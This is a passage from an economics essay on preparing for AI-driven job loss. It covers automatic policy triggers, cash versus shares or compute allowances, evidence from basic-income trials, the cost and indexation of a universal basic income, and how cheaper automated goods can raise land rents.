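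Other figures look strong. The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest in more than 57 years and there were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person. But it also describes young Americans as almost shut out of the labour market.

That fits the evidence on jobs exposed to AI. Korinek and colleagues, using largely 2025 data, put normal unemployment among cognitive workers at 2.9%, lower than for other workers. The warning sign is American evidence, cited by Anthropic (2026), that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. Beginners who never get hired don't appear in layoff figures, and they don't count as unemployed if they stop looking for work.

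Counts of AI layoffs are a poor guide to the speed of takeoff. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, records the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports that, by the firm's count, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the total, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of the total. They blamed economic conditions more often. Announced cuts of all kinds were down 41% from the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

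These are announcements, and some concern plans that stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for instance, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. A company might name AI because it sounds better than weak sales, or avoid naming it for fear of criticism. The monthly figure also varies widely. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that November's was more than 16 times October's and puts the total since the count began in 2023 at 214,218. That total is about 7% of the 3 million people out of work in Dynan and colleagues' third scenario.

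### Automatic triggers

A law can specify in advance what happens in several scenarios. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass a law now that gives displaced workers extra help if unemployment stays above a set level. A law could also have the government start buying shares if capital's share of income passes a set level. Both measures would then start without further legislation.

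If the state waits for the capital share to rise before buying shares, it will probably miss much of the windfall, because share prices are likely to rise first. It would make more sense to buy some shares early and use the labour share to decide when payments start or increase.

The unemployment rate could rise little even if many people lose work. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, it rises by only two points, which would take it from 4% to 6%, because two thirds of the people who lose work leave the labour force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prescribes expanded unemployment insurance for a scenario with 10% unemployment, and considers basic income, public funds and shared equity for unprecedented unemployment. If a law used those levels as triggers, neither response would start in the fourth scenario.

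Workers can also keep their jobs and take lower pay. When Korinek and colleagues rerun their extreme scenario with wages that adjust immediately, cognitive workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. Overall unemployment is 3.1%, below normal, but the labour share still falls to about 45%. A trigger based on the labour share would respond to this case, and one based on the share of adults in work would respond to Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario earlier than one based on the unemployment rate.

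Bayraktar proposes a more elaborate rule. A surcharge on AI rents (profits above what was needed to make the investment happen) would pay for rebates to poorer workers in exposed jobs. It would apply when further automation cost exposed workers more than it added to other people's spending and pay. For each extra dollar of AI rent, he adds 1.6 cents of spending by shareholders and 0.5 cents of higher pay across the economy, then subtracts 2.5 cents of pay that exposed workers lose. The result is about −0.36 cents, so the surcharge would apply today.

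However, he assumed the two pay figures for illustration. Within the ranges he considers plausible, the result runs from −1.9 to +1.6 cents. A surcharge that depended on such an uncertain number could switch on and off with every data revision, and companies would struggle to plan around it.

The harm from a false alarm depends on which policy it triggers. If the government borrowed to make an unnecessary payment of 1% of GDP for a year, it would add about one percentage point to a debt-to-GDP ratio already on course to rise by 74 points, and households would at least have the money. An unnecessary tax on AI profits could do more lasting harm by discouraging investment that would have raised incomes.

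If the warning comes late, workers can suffer harm that later payments can't fully repair. Dynan and colleagues review the evidence from earlier shocks. A decade after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. Areas that lost factories to Chinese competition later regained jobs, but almost all of them went to newcomers. Long-serving men who lose their jobs have higher death rates for at least 20 years.

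It therefore makes sense to start small payments on fairly weak evidence and demand stronger evidence before imposing a heavy tax. For example, payments could begin when the labour share drops by two points within two years, and increase if it keeps dropping. The modest scenario, with a total drop of 0.6 points, would not trigger payments, while the extreme one easily would. A business cycle might also trigger them occasionally, which is another reason to start small.

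### What has to be ready before takeoff

In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers called for guardrails before AI transforms the economy, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Much of the plan can wait until AI's effects are clearer, but a few parts would be very hard to improvise.

One is a way to pay people. American unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, and it excludes some groups. When the government expanded it during the COVID recession, errors and fraud became a serious problem. A reliable list of who should receive money and a tested way to send it would be useful even if AI had little effect on jobs.

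A public stake in companies also has to come early, because share prices rise once investors expect higher profits. Dynan and colleagues suggest modest purchases through a public wealth fund, which a later government could expand. Borrowing to buy the shares exposes the state to some financial risk, but this is limited while the fund is small. The law should also set out in advance the triggers, the exact statistics they use, and the power to tax capital more heavily. Owners who have already received most of the gains will be better able to block all of these measures.

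The size of the payments, the final tax rates and any permanent basic income can be decided later. So can public job programmes and shorter working weeks, which make sense only if jobs stay scarce. In a fast takeoff, the government can also borrow for a while before it raises the revenue. If output grows 15% in a year and the government pays 8% interest on its existing debt, borrowing the entire 9% of GDP for transfers raises debt from 101% of GDP to only about 104%, leaving aside the rest of the budget. With 2% growth and 3% interest, the same borrowing would raise it to 111%. But lenders will finance the payments only if they believe the government can eventually tax the new income, so it needs the legal power to tax that income before it needs the revenue.

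## Choosing what people receive: cash, services, shares or computing power

Trammell and Ho compare this choice to the familiar argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. People who receive cash can spend it on food or rent, or invest it in shares. A government that gives them something specific instead needs to believe that they would choose badly, that their choices affect everyone else, or that it can provide the thing more cheaply than they could buy it.

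### Cash and free services

Cash suits people with different needs and is simple to send. Musk is its most optimistic supporter. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him as predicting that "there will be universal high income" and "no need to save money", and that work will be optional in less than 20 years. A universal high income differs from a basic income only in size. Trammell and Ho point out that a UBI set at a fixed percentage of GDP would automatically become a high income if GDP exploded. Acting on Musk's remark about saving would be risky, since a household that spent its savings now would have nothing to fall back on if the payments started late.

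Free services have the clearest advantage where needs differ widely. As Korinek and Juelfs (2022) note in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, healthcare and education naturally go to the people who need them. If everyone received $1,000 a month and had to buy their own healthcare, a healthy person might live on that, but someone whose treatment cost $3,000 a month could not. The state can also provide some services, such as public transport and policing, more cheaply than individuals could. These arguments are much weaker for food and clothing, where tastes differ and shops already compete.

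### Shares and computing power

Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, backed cash payments early on. He founded OpenResearch, the nonprofit that ran a large American cash trial, according to the news site The 19th (2024). His belief that AI might make some form of basic income necessary drove the project, as the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* explains. By May 2026, Knight reports, Altman had told The Atlantic that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He now favours "universal basic compute" or public wealth funds, which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces.

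Korinek and Juelfs describe a 2021 proposal by Altman that would require large companies to give shares to a public fund, which would pay every citizen each year.

The main attraction of shares is that they spread the risks of new technology. If AI makes companies far more profitable, everyone who owns shares gets a higher income without a new law, and if the boom fails, their income falls. A fixed cash payment stays the same in both cases, though a government could link it to economic growth. Shares also give people more control over capital than cash does, which matters if they can't rely on the state to keep paying.

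People who receive shares may not keep them. Trammell and Ho worry that many would save too little or invest badly because they are used to being able to live by working. Someone who sold her shares early could end up with neither a wage nor a dividend. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop her from using the shares to pay for an emergency.

Compute means the chips and data centres on which AI runs. A compute allowance would let each person use a certain amount of it every month, and its value would depend heavily on how it was defined. If the allowance were a fixed quantity that people could rent out for $500 a month, and the price of compute halved every year, it would be worth only $62.50 a month after three years. That would make it poor insurance against falling wages, because in Restrepo's model cheap compute is what would push wages down. An allowance defined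 as a fraction of the world's compute would hold its value better. If capacity doubled each year while the price halved, a share that started at $500 a month would still bring in $500.

At that point the allowance closely resembles a share in the data centres, and giving people the shares would be simpler. If people can't sell or rent out their compute, it could help someone who wants to start a business, but it won't pay a pensioner's heating bill. Altman also has a commercial interest in the idea, since an allowance that people had to spend on AI would bring customers to companies like his.

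### When it makes sense to pay people to work

A government could instead keep paying people through jobs, even when employers no longer need their work. In October 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Local bodies would run the jobs, which would pay at least $25 an hour, or $52,000 a year for full-time work. Governments can also top up low wages, as the American Earned Income Tax Credit does, or require companies to hire a set number of workers for every million dollars of profit.

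To judge such schemes, Korinek and Juelfs first work out who would choose to work at all. In their model, a person needs an amount c₀ to survive, receives T from sources other than work, and could earn w by working full time. If T and w together are less than c₀, she dies. If T alone is less than c₀, she has to work. Once T is above c₀, she works only if w is higher than:

w̄ = v′(1) ÷ u′(T − c₀)

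The lowest wage that would attract someone into work equals the value she places on a little free time when she isn't working at all, divided by the value of an extra dollar of spending. An extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. If utility rises with the logarithm of spending above subsistence, this wage rises in proportion to her income above subsistence. Suppose subsistence costs $10,000 a year, and a person with $30,000 of other income would start working only for a full-time wage above $10,000. With $70,000 of other income, she would have three times as much above subsistence, so she would need more than $30,000.

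Automation lowers the wage w and, if people share in the gains, raises the transfer T. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that society should phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Many welfare systems do nearly the opposite by requiring people with low earning power to work for their benefits.

This conclusion leaves out the fact that people get more than money from a job. But someone who loves teaching can carry on for little or no pay if she has another income, so her enjoyment is no reason to subsidise her. A subsidy makes sense only if her work has benefits that she ignores when deciding whether to do it. Some of these go to other people: work creates social ties, and widespread employment may keep a country politically stable. Others go to the worker herself, who may not realise how much she would miss a regular routine and company. The best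 subsidy is the sum of the two:

subsidy = benefit to others + (true benefit to the worker − benefit she expects)

Korinek and Juelfs measure these benefits in utility and divide by the value of an extra dollar to convert them into money. Suppose an hour of a woman's work gives other people companionship worth $3 to them. It also gives her structure and contact worth $5, but she notices only $3 of that. The subsidy should then be $5 an hour, which is the $3 benefit to others plus the $2 she overlooks. If her commute mostly adds to traffic jams, or she works long hours to outrank her neighbours, the right policy could be a tax.

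Korinek and Juelfs doubt that people would agree on the size of these benefits, and they expect society to find better ways to provide them in the long run. But they accept that governments may want to support jobs during the transition. A job guarantee would probably do the most good if the work is useful, such as visiting lonely people, because workers who know their work isn't needed may get little sense of purpose from it.

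They also cite a Gallup survey in which about 65% of American employees were not engaged in their work, and infer that these people could happily give up their jobs in return for less than their current wage. That goes too far, because a bored employee may still value the routine and her colleagues.

### The cash trials

American organisations have run more than 150 guaranteed-income programmes since 2018, with over 50,000 recipients, according to The 19th. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports how OpenResearch's trial, among the most thorough, affected work. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar German trial, and *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) examined an experiment by the Finnish government. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues,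 2023) followed villages in Kenya that received money from the charity GiveDirectly. All four studies compared people or villages chosen at random with others who didn't get the full payment.

Alaska's dividend is different because every eligible resident gets it. The result in the table comes from a 2022 study by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, as Bernhard and colleagues summarise it.

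| Place | Recipients | Payment | Duration | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 adults on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 3.9 percentage points fewer in work; 1.4 fewer hours a week |
| Germany | 107 adults living alone, aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No detectable change in employment; 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month, replacing benefits | 2 years | No detectable change in the first year |
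| Kenya | Every adult in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day | 12 years | No change in total work; a shift to self-employment |
| Alaska | Residents of the state | $1,606 in 2019 | Permanent | No change in employment; 1.8 points more part-time work |

### Effects on work

The American payments raised household incomes by about 40%, from an average of $29,900. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For every dollar of payment, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents, and the effect on earnings grew over the three years.

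The estimate depends on how researchers measure employment. In surveys, recipients were 2.2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, who received $50 a month. In employers' reports to the state, the gap was 6.6 points, though these reports leave out much freelance and gig work. Vivalt and colleagues' preferred figure of 3.9 points combines both. Researchers who rely only on surveys may therefore underestimate how much people cut back on work.

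The German trial was too small to contradict the American one on employment, though their results look different. Its margin of error was about five percentage points either way, wide enough to include the American trial's fall of 3.9 points. Hours fell by almost the same amount in both trials. About 3% of the German recipients moved to part-time work, although that shift could be due to chance.

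The Finnish experiment instead tested letting unemployed people keep a payment when they found a job. The €560 roughly matched what they already received after tax, so it didn't make them richer while they were out of work. On average, someone who took a job paying €2,000 a month ended up about €1,150 better off than on benefits, compared with €690 under the normal rules. Yet in the first year recipients worked only 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

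In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 more days than the comparison group, but by then the government had tightened the normal benefit rules, which affected the two groups differently. The experiment also freed recipients from the duty to look for work, yet most of those offered help finding a job still used it. So neither increasing the reward for working nor removing the duty to look for work changed behaviour much. Verho and colleagues suspect that many recipients lacked the skills for the better-paid jobs that would have rewarded them most.

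In Kenya, people spent fewer hours working on other people's farms and slightly more running their own businesses. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their combined income after costs nearly doubled.

Recipients in the American trial used most of the time they gained for leisure. Leisure is valuable, but supporters often hope that a basic income will let people train, care for children or wait for a better job. Recipients spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills, and detailed questions about working conditions showed no improvement in their jobs. They gained an average of only 1.4 hours a week, which leaves little time to prepare for a new career. Younger recipients may have studied more, and in Germany about 3% more people enrolled in training or education.

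### Spending, health and prices

More than half of the American recipients' extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport (Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). They saved almost nothing. The best estimate is that they ended the trial about $1,000 deeper in debt than the comparison group, but it is uncertain enough that they may have saved some money. German recipients, who started out better off, saved about a third of the money and gave away 7 to 8% (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*).

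Poor people in the American trial had urgent uses for money and spent a temporary payment almost as soon as it arrived. Many people in their position would probably sell any shares they received, if the law let them.

The results for health differ even more. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that American recipients felt much less stress and had more reliable access to food in the first year, but these gains disappeared. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals more. Their physical health didn't improve, and blood tests showed no lasting benefit. The trial was large enough to rule out even small average gains in physical or mental health. Miller and colleagues conclude that health insurance or cheaper medicines would do more for health than cash. This is some of the best evidence for providing services, at least in a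 country where many people have no health insurance.

In Germany, recipients' mental health improved by about 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, and recipients slept longer and saw their friends more. Across surveys taken 6 and 18 months after the last payment, 91% of the overall improvement remained.

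Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the payments had larger effects in Germany because each recipient lived alone when the trial began and controlled the whole sum. The American households had three members on average, so $1,000 came to about $333 each. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and more generous benefits. These explanations are plausible, but the trials differed in too many ways to test them. The German results also depend on the self-reported feelings of 107 people, out of more than two million who signed up.

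In Kenya, the long-term payments substantially reduced depression and raised total spending by 5%, with nearly all of the increase going to food. They protected recipients less well during the pandemic. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients were somewhat less hungry, sick and depressed than people in other villages, but had lost the extra income from their new businesses.

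The Kenyan trial is also the only one of the four that could show much about local prices, because whole villages received money. It covered 295 villages, of which 100 received nothing, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. The payments equaled about 15% of spending in the comparison villages. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices at nearby markets, but their measurements were too rough to rule out a meaningful rise.

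Wages in farming and construction did rise, and so did land values. Across the payment schemes, owners' estimates of their land's value rose by more than the money they had received. Some of that increase reflects new buildings and improvements, and owners may have been too optimistic. But it suggests that landowners might collect part of any large payment through higher rents, because land can't be brought in from elsewhere to meet higher demand, as food can.

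### What the trials leave out

All of these recipients lived in economies where people could still earn wages. The average American household in the trial had about $41,900 a year including the payment, and would have had only the $12,000 payment without its other income. The trial measured the effect of adding to a family's income, but after full automation a payment would have to replace most of that income. Testing this would require participants who had permanently lost the chance of paid work, and researchers could not ethically put people in that position.

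Most of the payments were also temporary. A worker who quits because of a three-year payment will have to find another job when it ends, with a gap in her career. More people would probably quit if the money were guaranteed for life. Alaska's dividend has no end date, but at $134 a month it is far too small to live on. Kenya's payments last 12 years and cover basic needs, but the recipients are subsistence farmers with few jobs nearby, so their choices are a poor guide to what office workers in Chicago would do.

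A trial with 107 recipients in a country of over 80 million can't affect wages, rents or social habits. If everyone received the money and worked less, employers would have to pay more to attract staff. Korinek and Juelfs call this a multiplier, because people would gain from higher wages as well as from the payment. The rise in Kenyan wages fits that prediction. A social multiplier might also work in the other direction, because it is easier to stop working when your friends are free on weekdays. None of the rich-country trials could detect that effect.

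Finally, almost nobody in the trials had to pay for them. Private donors funded the American payments, OpenResearch's research director told Texas Standard, and about 140,000 people donated to the German ones, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Finland used public money but didn't raise the participants' taxes. In a national scheme, many people would pay more in tax than they received, and they might work less too, but the trials measured only the effects on people who gained.

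The Kenyan price results are also hard to apply elsewhere because the money came from outside. Donations added to total spending in the villages, whereas taxes would have taken some spending away, so a tax-funded national payment might raise prices less. But shopkeepers could restock from places where nobody was receiving extra money. A national payment would leave fewer such places, so it might raise prices more.

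### When less work stops being a problem

The usual objection to basic income is that people will work less and everyone else will have to support them. Today that cost is modest. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that each German recipient paid about €90 a month less in tax and social insurance, so a €1,200 monthly payment cost about €1,290, though the estimate is uncertain. Korinek and Juelfs argue that someone who quits after receiving a UBI was working only because she was short of money, and that her decision isn't a distortion. That is true from her point of view, but other taxpayers still lose about €90 a month.

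The loss shrinks if wages fall. If hourly pay fell by nine tenths and tax rates stayed the same, the same cut in hours would cost about €9. If machines could do every task and labour earned only 1% of all income, everyone stopping work would reduce output by roughly 1%. There would then be little reason to keep the payment low just to push people into jobs.

The objection could grow stronger before it weakens. In the partly automated economy that Jones and Tonetti describe, a few tasks that still need people limit the output of everything else. If nurses and electricians do those tasks and a generous payment leads many of them to retire, the damage could be much larger than it would be now. Starting with a small payment would limit this risk. Korinek and Juelfs also recommend starting small, but because existing benefits are currently better at reaching the people who need them most. They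 want the payment to grow automatically as workers' earning opportunities decline.

If output stops depending on human work, the main worries about a payment will concern what people do with their lives. Korinek and Juelfs cite a research review that links job loss to worse health, social withdrawal, family breakdown and poorer school results for workers' children. Bohmann and colleagues note that a job gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose and a place in society, whatever it pays. German recipients reported a stronger sense of purpose, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but nearly all of them still got these benefits from their jobs, so we can't tell from this result how they would have felt without them.

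Unlike unemployment, retirement makes people happier on average, which offers some hope for a world without work. Korinek and Juelfs attribute the difference to social customs and the belief that retired people have earned their rest. They suggest that people could come to see the end of work as a collective retirement. But a retired person can look back on a career, and most of her friends have stopped working too. A 20-year-old who has never had a job would need some other source of pride, and creating one might take a generation.

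If hardly anyone worked, unemployment might lose its stigma. But people would still compare themselves with one another, and the most visible difference left might be how much capital they owned. Clever or hard-working people can raise their status through work, but they would have much less chance of doing so if status came from inherited shares.

People would also depend on whoever paid them. In the trials, recipients could go back to their wages when the money stopped, but after full automation people would have no wages to go back to. This is a strong reason to prefer property to a monthly payment, yet owning property doesn't necessarily make people feel secure. In Kenyan villages that received a single large sum, businesses did at least as well as in villages with long-term payments, but people's mental health improved less. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this was because recipients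 had put the money into risky businesses and knew that no more was coming.

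## Setting the size of the payment and how it grows

The American trial paid $1,000 a month. Paying that to every adult in the country would cost about $3.24 trillion a year. The tables in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) show 341.8 million residents in July 2025, of whom 72.0 million were under 18. The remaining 269.8 million adults would each receive $12,000 a year.

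The payment would take 10% of GDP, which averaged $32.2 trillion over the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to quarterly figures in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. It would take 60% of that year's total federal revenue, which WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) puts at $5.40 trillion. If the government had borrowed the whole cost, the deficit would have risen from about 6% of GDP to 16%.

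As a rule of thumb, every $100 a month for each adult costs 1% of GDP. A payment of $1,000 a month is below the official poverty line for a person living alone, which was just under $16,000 a year in 2024. Paying every adult $16,000 a year would cost 13.4% of GDP. Paying each adult $1,000 a month and each child $500 would cost 11.4%.

### Gross and net cost

The $3.24 trillion is the gross cost, and much of it would go to people who pay it back in tax. Suppose the $12,000 comes with a new 50% tax on other income, which stops once it has taken back the whole payment. Someone with no other income keeps $12,000, and someone with $12,000 of other income keeps $6,000. Anyone with $24,000 or more of other income keeps none of it. The net cost is the sum of what people keep, and other taxpayers have to cover it.

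Paying $12,000 each to five adults with incomes of $0, $12,000, $24,000, $60,000 and $150,000 has a gross cost of $60,000 but a net cost of only $18,000, or 30% of the gross. *The Cost of Basic Income* (2024) applied this approach to the whole United States, using data from the mid-2010s and a larger payment of $20,000 per adult and $10,000 per child. The gross cost was $5.69 trillion and the net cost was $1.82 trillion, or 32% of the gross. At that ratio, the $12,000 payment would have a net cost of about $1 trillion, or 3% of GDP. The true figure is probably lower, because a smaller payment leaves fewer people below the break-even income.

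The net figure is the right measure of how much money moves from richer people to poorer ones, but it does not show the effect on incentives. Anyone earning less than $24,000 would lose half of each extra dollar, on top of existing taxes. A means-tested benefit that shrank by 50 cents for each dollar earned would have the same net cost and the same effect on incentives, but far less money would pass through the Treasury.

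Automation would push the net cost towards the gross cost. If four of the five adults lost their incomes and the fifth collected the entire $246,000, the gross cost would still be $60,000, but the net cost would rise to $48,000. For a world without wages, the 10% of GDP is therefore a better guide than the 3%. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that, as its income-tax base shrank, Britain could afford a safety net only to the extent that it taxed the rent from automation.

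### When AI profits could cover the payment

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how capable AI would have to be for its profits to fund a UBI of 11% of GDP, which was roughly the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month when he made the estimate. He assumes that machines do a fixed 42% of tasks, that no new jobs appear, and that all tasks are essential, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.66 between them.

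His government budget is simple:

payment ÷ GDP = public share × (1 − cost share) × capital's share of income

The public share is the fraction of capital income that the government collects, through taxes or ownership. Nayebi sets it at 14.5%, based on the average federal tax rate on corporate profits. The cost share is the fraction lost to running, training and overseeing AI, which he puts at 50 to 60%. Capital's share of income rises with AI capability, γ, which equals 1 for the automation that existed before AI. The capability needed to pay for the UBI is:

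γ* = [(B/Y) ÷ (Θ(1 − c)R₀)]^σ, where R₀ = α^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^((σ − 1)/σ)

B/Y is the payment as a fraction of GDP, Θ is the public share, c is the cost share and σ is the elasticity. R₀ is capital's share of income when γ is 1. It depends on the fraction of tasks that machines do (α), general productivity (A) and the ratio of capital to output (κ).

Nayebi concludes that AI has to become five to six times as productive as earlier automation to fund the payment. With Nayebi's numbers, R₀ is about 14% and the public share is 14.5%. At a cost share of 50%, the government collects 0.145 × 0.5 × 14%, or about 1% of GDP. It needs 11%, nearly 11 times as much, and 11 to the power of 0.66 gives a threshold of about five. At a cost share of 60%, the threshold is closer to six. If capability doubled every year from 2025, it would reach the threshold in about 2028, and if it doubled every ten years, in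 about 2052. Raising the public share to a third would lower the threshold to about three.

These results conflict with the model's own budget. With a public share of 14.5% and a cost share of 50%, collecting 11% of GDP would require capital to receive 152% of all income. Even if capital received all income, the government would collect only 7.25% of GDP, however good AI became. The table shows the capital share that the budget requires.

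| Public share of capital income | Capital share needed if costs take half | Capital share needed with no deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 152% (impossible) | 76% |
| 25% | 88% | 44% |
| 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 44% | 22% |

The right-hand column may be more accurate. Nayebi takes his higher cost share from OpenAI's profit margins, but much of what OpenAI spends on computing is income for the owners of chips and data centres, whom the government can also tax. But the government already spends the corporate tax it collects, while the model assigns all of it to the UBI.

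The result depends most on how Nayebi represents better AI. When machines get better at some essential tasks, spending usually shifts to the work that still needs people, as with Jones and Tonetti's weak links. If each machine in Nayebi's model simply produced five times as much, capital's share of income would fall from 14% to about 6%, and the UBI would become harder to fund.

He avoids this by having capability increase the weight of automated tasks in the production function, so that the economy needs more of what machines do. Capital's share then rises by assumption. Oddly, the change also implies that doubling AI capability, with the same machines and workers, would cut output by more than a third. So the "five to six times" does not measure productivity in the ordinary sense, and the dates based on it are not useful forecasts. The budget equation still holds, and under it a UBI's affordability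 depends on how far capital's share rises and how much of it the government can collect.

Nayebi also finds that weak competition makes a UBI easier to fund, because companies with few rivals earn larger profits for the government to share. At a cost share of 50%, his formula gives a threshold of about 2.4 for a monopoly, 4.1 for three equal firms, 4.6 for ten and 4.8 for perfect competition. The direction of this effect is plausible but its size is not, because his assumptions give a monopolist pure profits equal to all of GDP. Recipients would also pay the monopolist's prices, so each dollar of their UBI would buy less.

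### How the payment should grow

Inflation erodes a payment that the law fixes in dollars. Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October 2026, according to Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), which would have cut the purchasing power of a fixed $12,000 payment by about $440. A payment linked to prices would have risen to $12,456. The Los Angeles Times reported that hourly pay was up 3% in November, so a payment linked to pay would have risen to only $12,360. GDP in current dollars grew 5.9% over the year to the third quarter, so a payment linked to GDP would have risen to about $12,700, before any adjustment for population growth.

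These differences are small in a normal year but very large in a fast takeoff. If the economy grows 20% a year after inflation for ten years, output rises by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2. A payment that starts at 10% of GDP and rises only with inflation falls to 10 ÷ 6.2, or about 1.6% of GDP. The table compares the four rules, assuming that labour's share of income falls from 60% to 15% over the same ten years and the number of adults stays the same.

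| Payment linked to | Yearly payment after ten years, in today's prices | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | $12,000 | 1.6% |
| Total wages | $18,600 | 2.5% |
| GDP | $74,300 | 10% |
| Capital income | $157,900 | 21% |

The result in the first row may be welcome if the payment is meant only to prevent destitution, because a tax of under 2% of GDP would pay for the same standard of living. It would fall short if the payment is also meant to limit inequality, since recipients would fall far behind the owners of capital.

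Linking the payment to wages is the hardest rule to defend. In Korinek and Suh's fast scenarios, the final wage is about 64% below its starting level, which would cut a $12,000 payment to about $4,320 just when people had lost their other income.

Growiec and colleagues favour a UBI linked to capital income and funded by taxes on capital, so that spending matches revenue. A 25% tax on capital income pays for a UBI of 10% of GDP if capital receives 40% of GDP, and 21% if capital's share rises to 85%.

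A payment tied to capital income could fall in a recession because profits can drop sharply. If capital income fell 15%, recipients with no other income would lose $1,800 of their $12,000. Basing the payment on average capital income over several years would make the cut smaller, though the payment would then rise more slowly in a boom.

The size of a payment linked to capital income also depends on whether that income includes depreciation. National accounts normally include it, but owners need that money to replace worn-out or obsolete equipment. If capital received 60% of GDP and replacing equipment took 25% of GDP, only 35% would be left to share. AI hardware ages quickly, so a payment linked to capital income before depreciation could require more money than is available.

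A combined rule could pay the higher of two amounts, a minimum that rises with prices or a set share of capital income. It should compare the amounts themselves, not their yearly increases. Suppose prices are stable, and capital income falls 10% one year and fully recovers the next. A rule that always chose the larger increase would freeze the payment in the first year and raise it 11% in the second, even though capital income was only back to its starting level. After several recessions, the payment could outgrow the income meant to fund it.

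### Why cheap AI services need not make life cheap

AI may make software, advice and manufactured goods very cheap without adding any land in Manhattan. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models what happens to the price of something in fixed supply when other goods become easier to produce. People in the model own a general resource, which they can consume directly or turn into an automated good, and some of them own land. The total rent on land is:

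total rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

M is the total amount of the general resource, and qX is the part used to make the automated good. The weights β and γ are what people place on land and on consuming the general resource directly (this γ is unrelated to Nayebi's). People always spend β dollars on land for every γ dollars of the general resource they consume. When they spend less on automated goods, they have more to spend on both, but nobody can supply more land, so the extra spending on land only raises its price.

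If the weights are equal, every dollar the whole economy saves on automated goods becomes a dollar of rent. Suppose M is $100 billion and spending on automated goods falls from $40 billion to $10 billion. Total rent then rises from $60 billion to $90 billion. A tenant who used to spend $400 a month on automated goods, $300 on rent and $300 on everything else now spends only $100 on automated goods. But the rent on the same home rises to $450, so the landlord collects half of the $300 saving.

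Rents can fall as automation improves. If the price of automated goods halves and people buy three times as many, total spending on them goes up, which leaves less for land. Song shows that rents rise with better automation if the value people place on one more unit of automated goods falls by more than 1% for each 1% increase in consumption, and drop if it falls by less than 1%. Predicting rents therefore requires knowing how much more people will spend their money on automated goods, as well as the cost of AI.

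The model also leaves out the land and electricity that data centres use. If demand for AI grew fast enough to lower rents in the model, real data centres might bid up the price of both. New construction would hold down housing costs where planning rules let builders put more homes on the same land.

A UBI can itself raise rents if the people who receive it spend more of an extra dollar on housing than the people who pay for it. Suppose the government taxes $100 from someone who would have spent $10 of it on land and gives it to someone who spends $30 of it on land. Spending on land rises by $20 at first. If landowners then spend a fifth of their extra income on land, total rent eventually rises by $25. If recipients spend every extra dollar competing for the same homes and taxpayers would have spent nothing on them, landlords collect the entire payment. The rise in land values in the Kenyan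 trial suggests that the effect is real, but the trial can't show how large it would be in a rich country.

Even if everyone had the same amount of cash, access to scarce things would be unequal. In Song's model, the share of land a person gets to use is an average of their share of land ownership and their share of other purchasing power. If 100 people have equal purchasing power but one of them owns all the land, and the two shares are weighted equally, the landowner gets to use 50.5% of the land and everyone else gets 0.5% each. Spreading land ownership would reduce inequality in this case, but it could increase inequality where landowners have little else, such as pensioners with valuable homes and small incomes.

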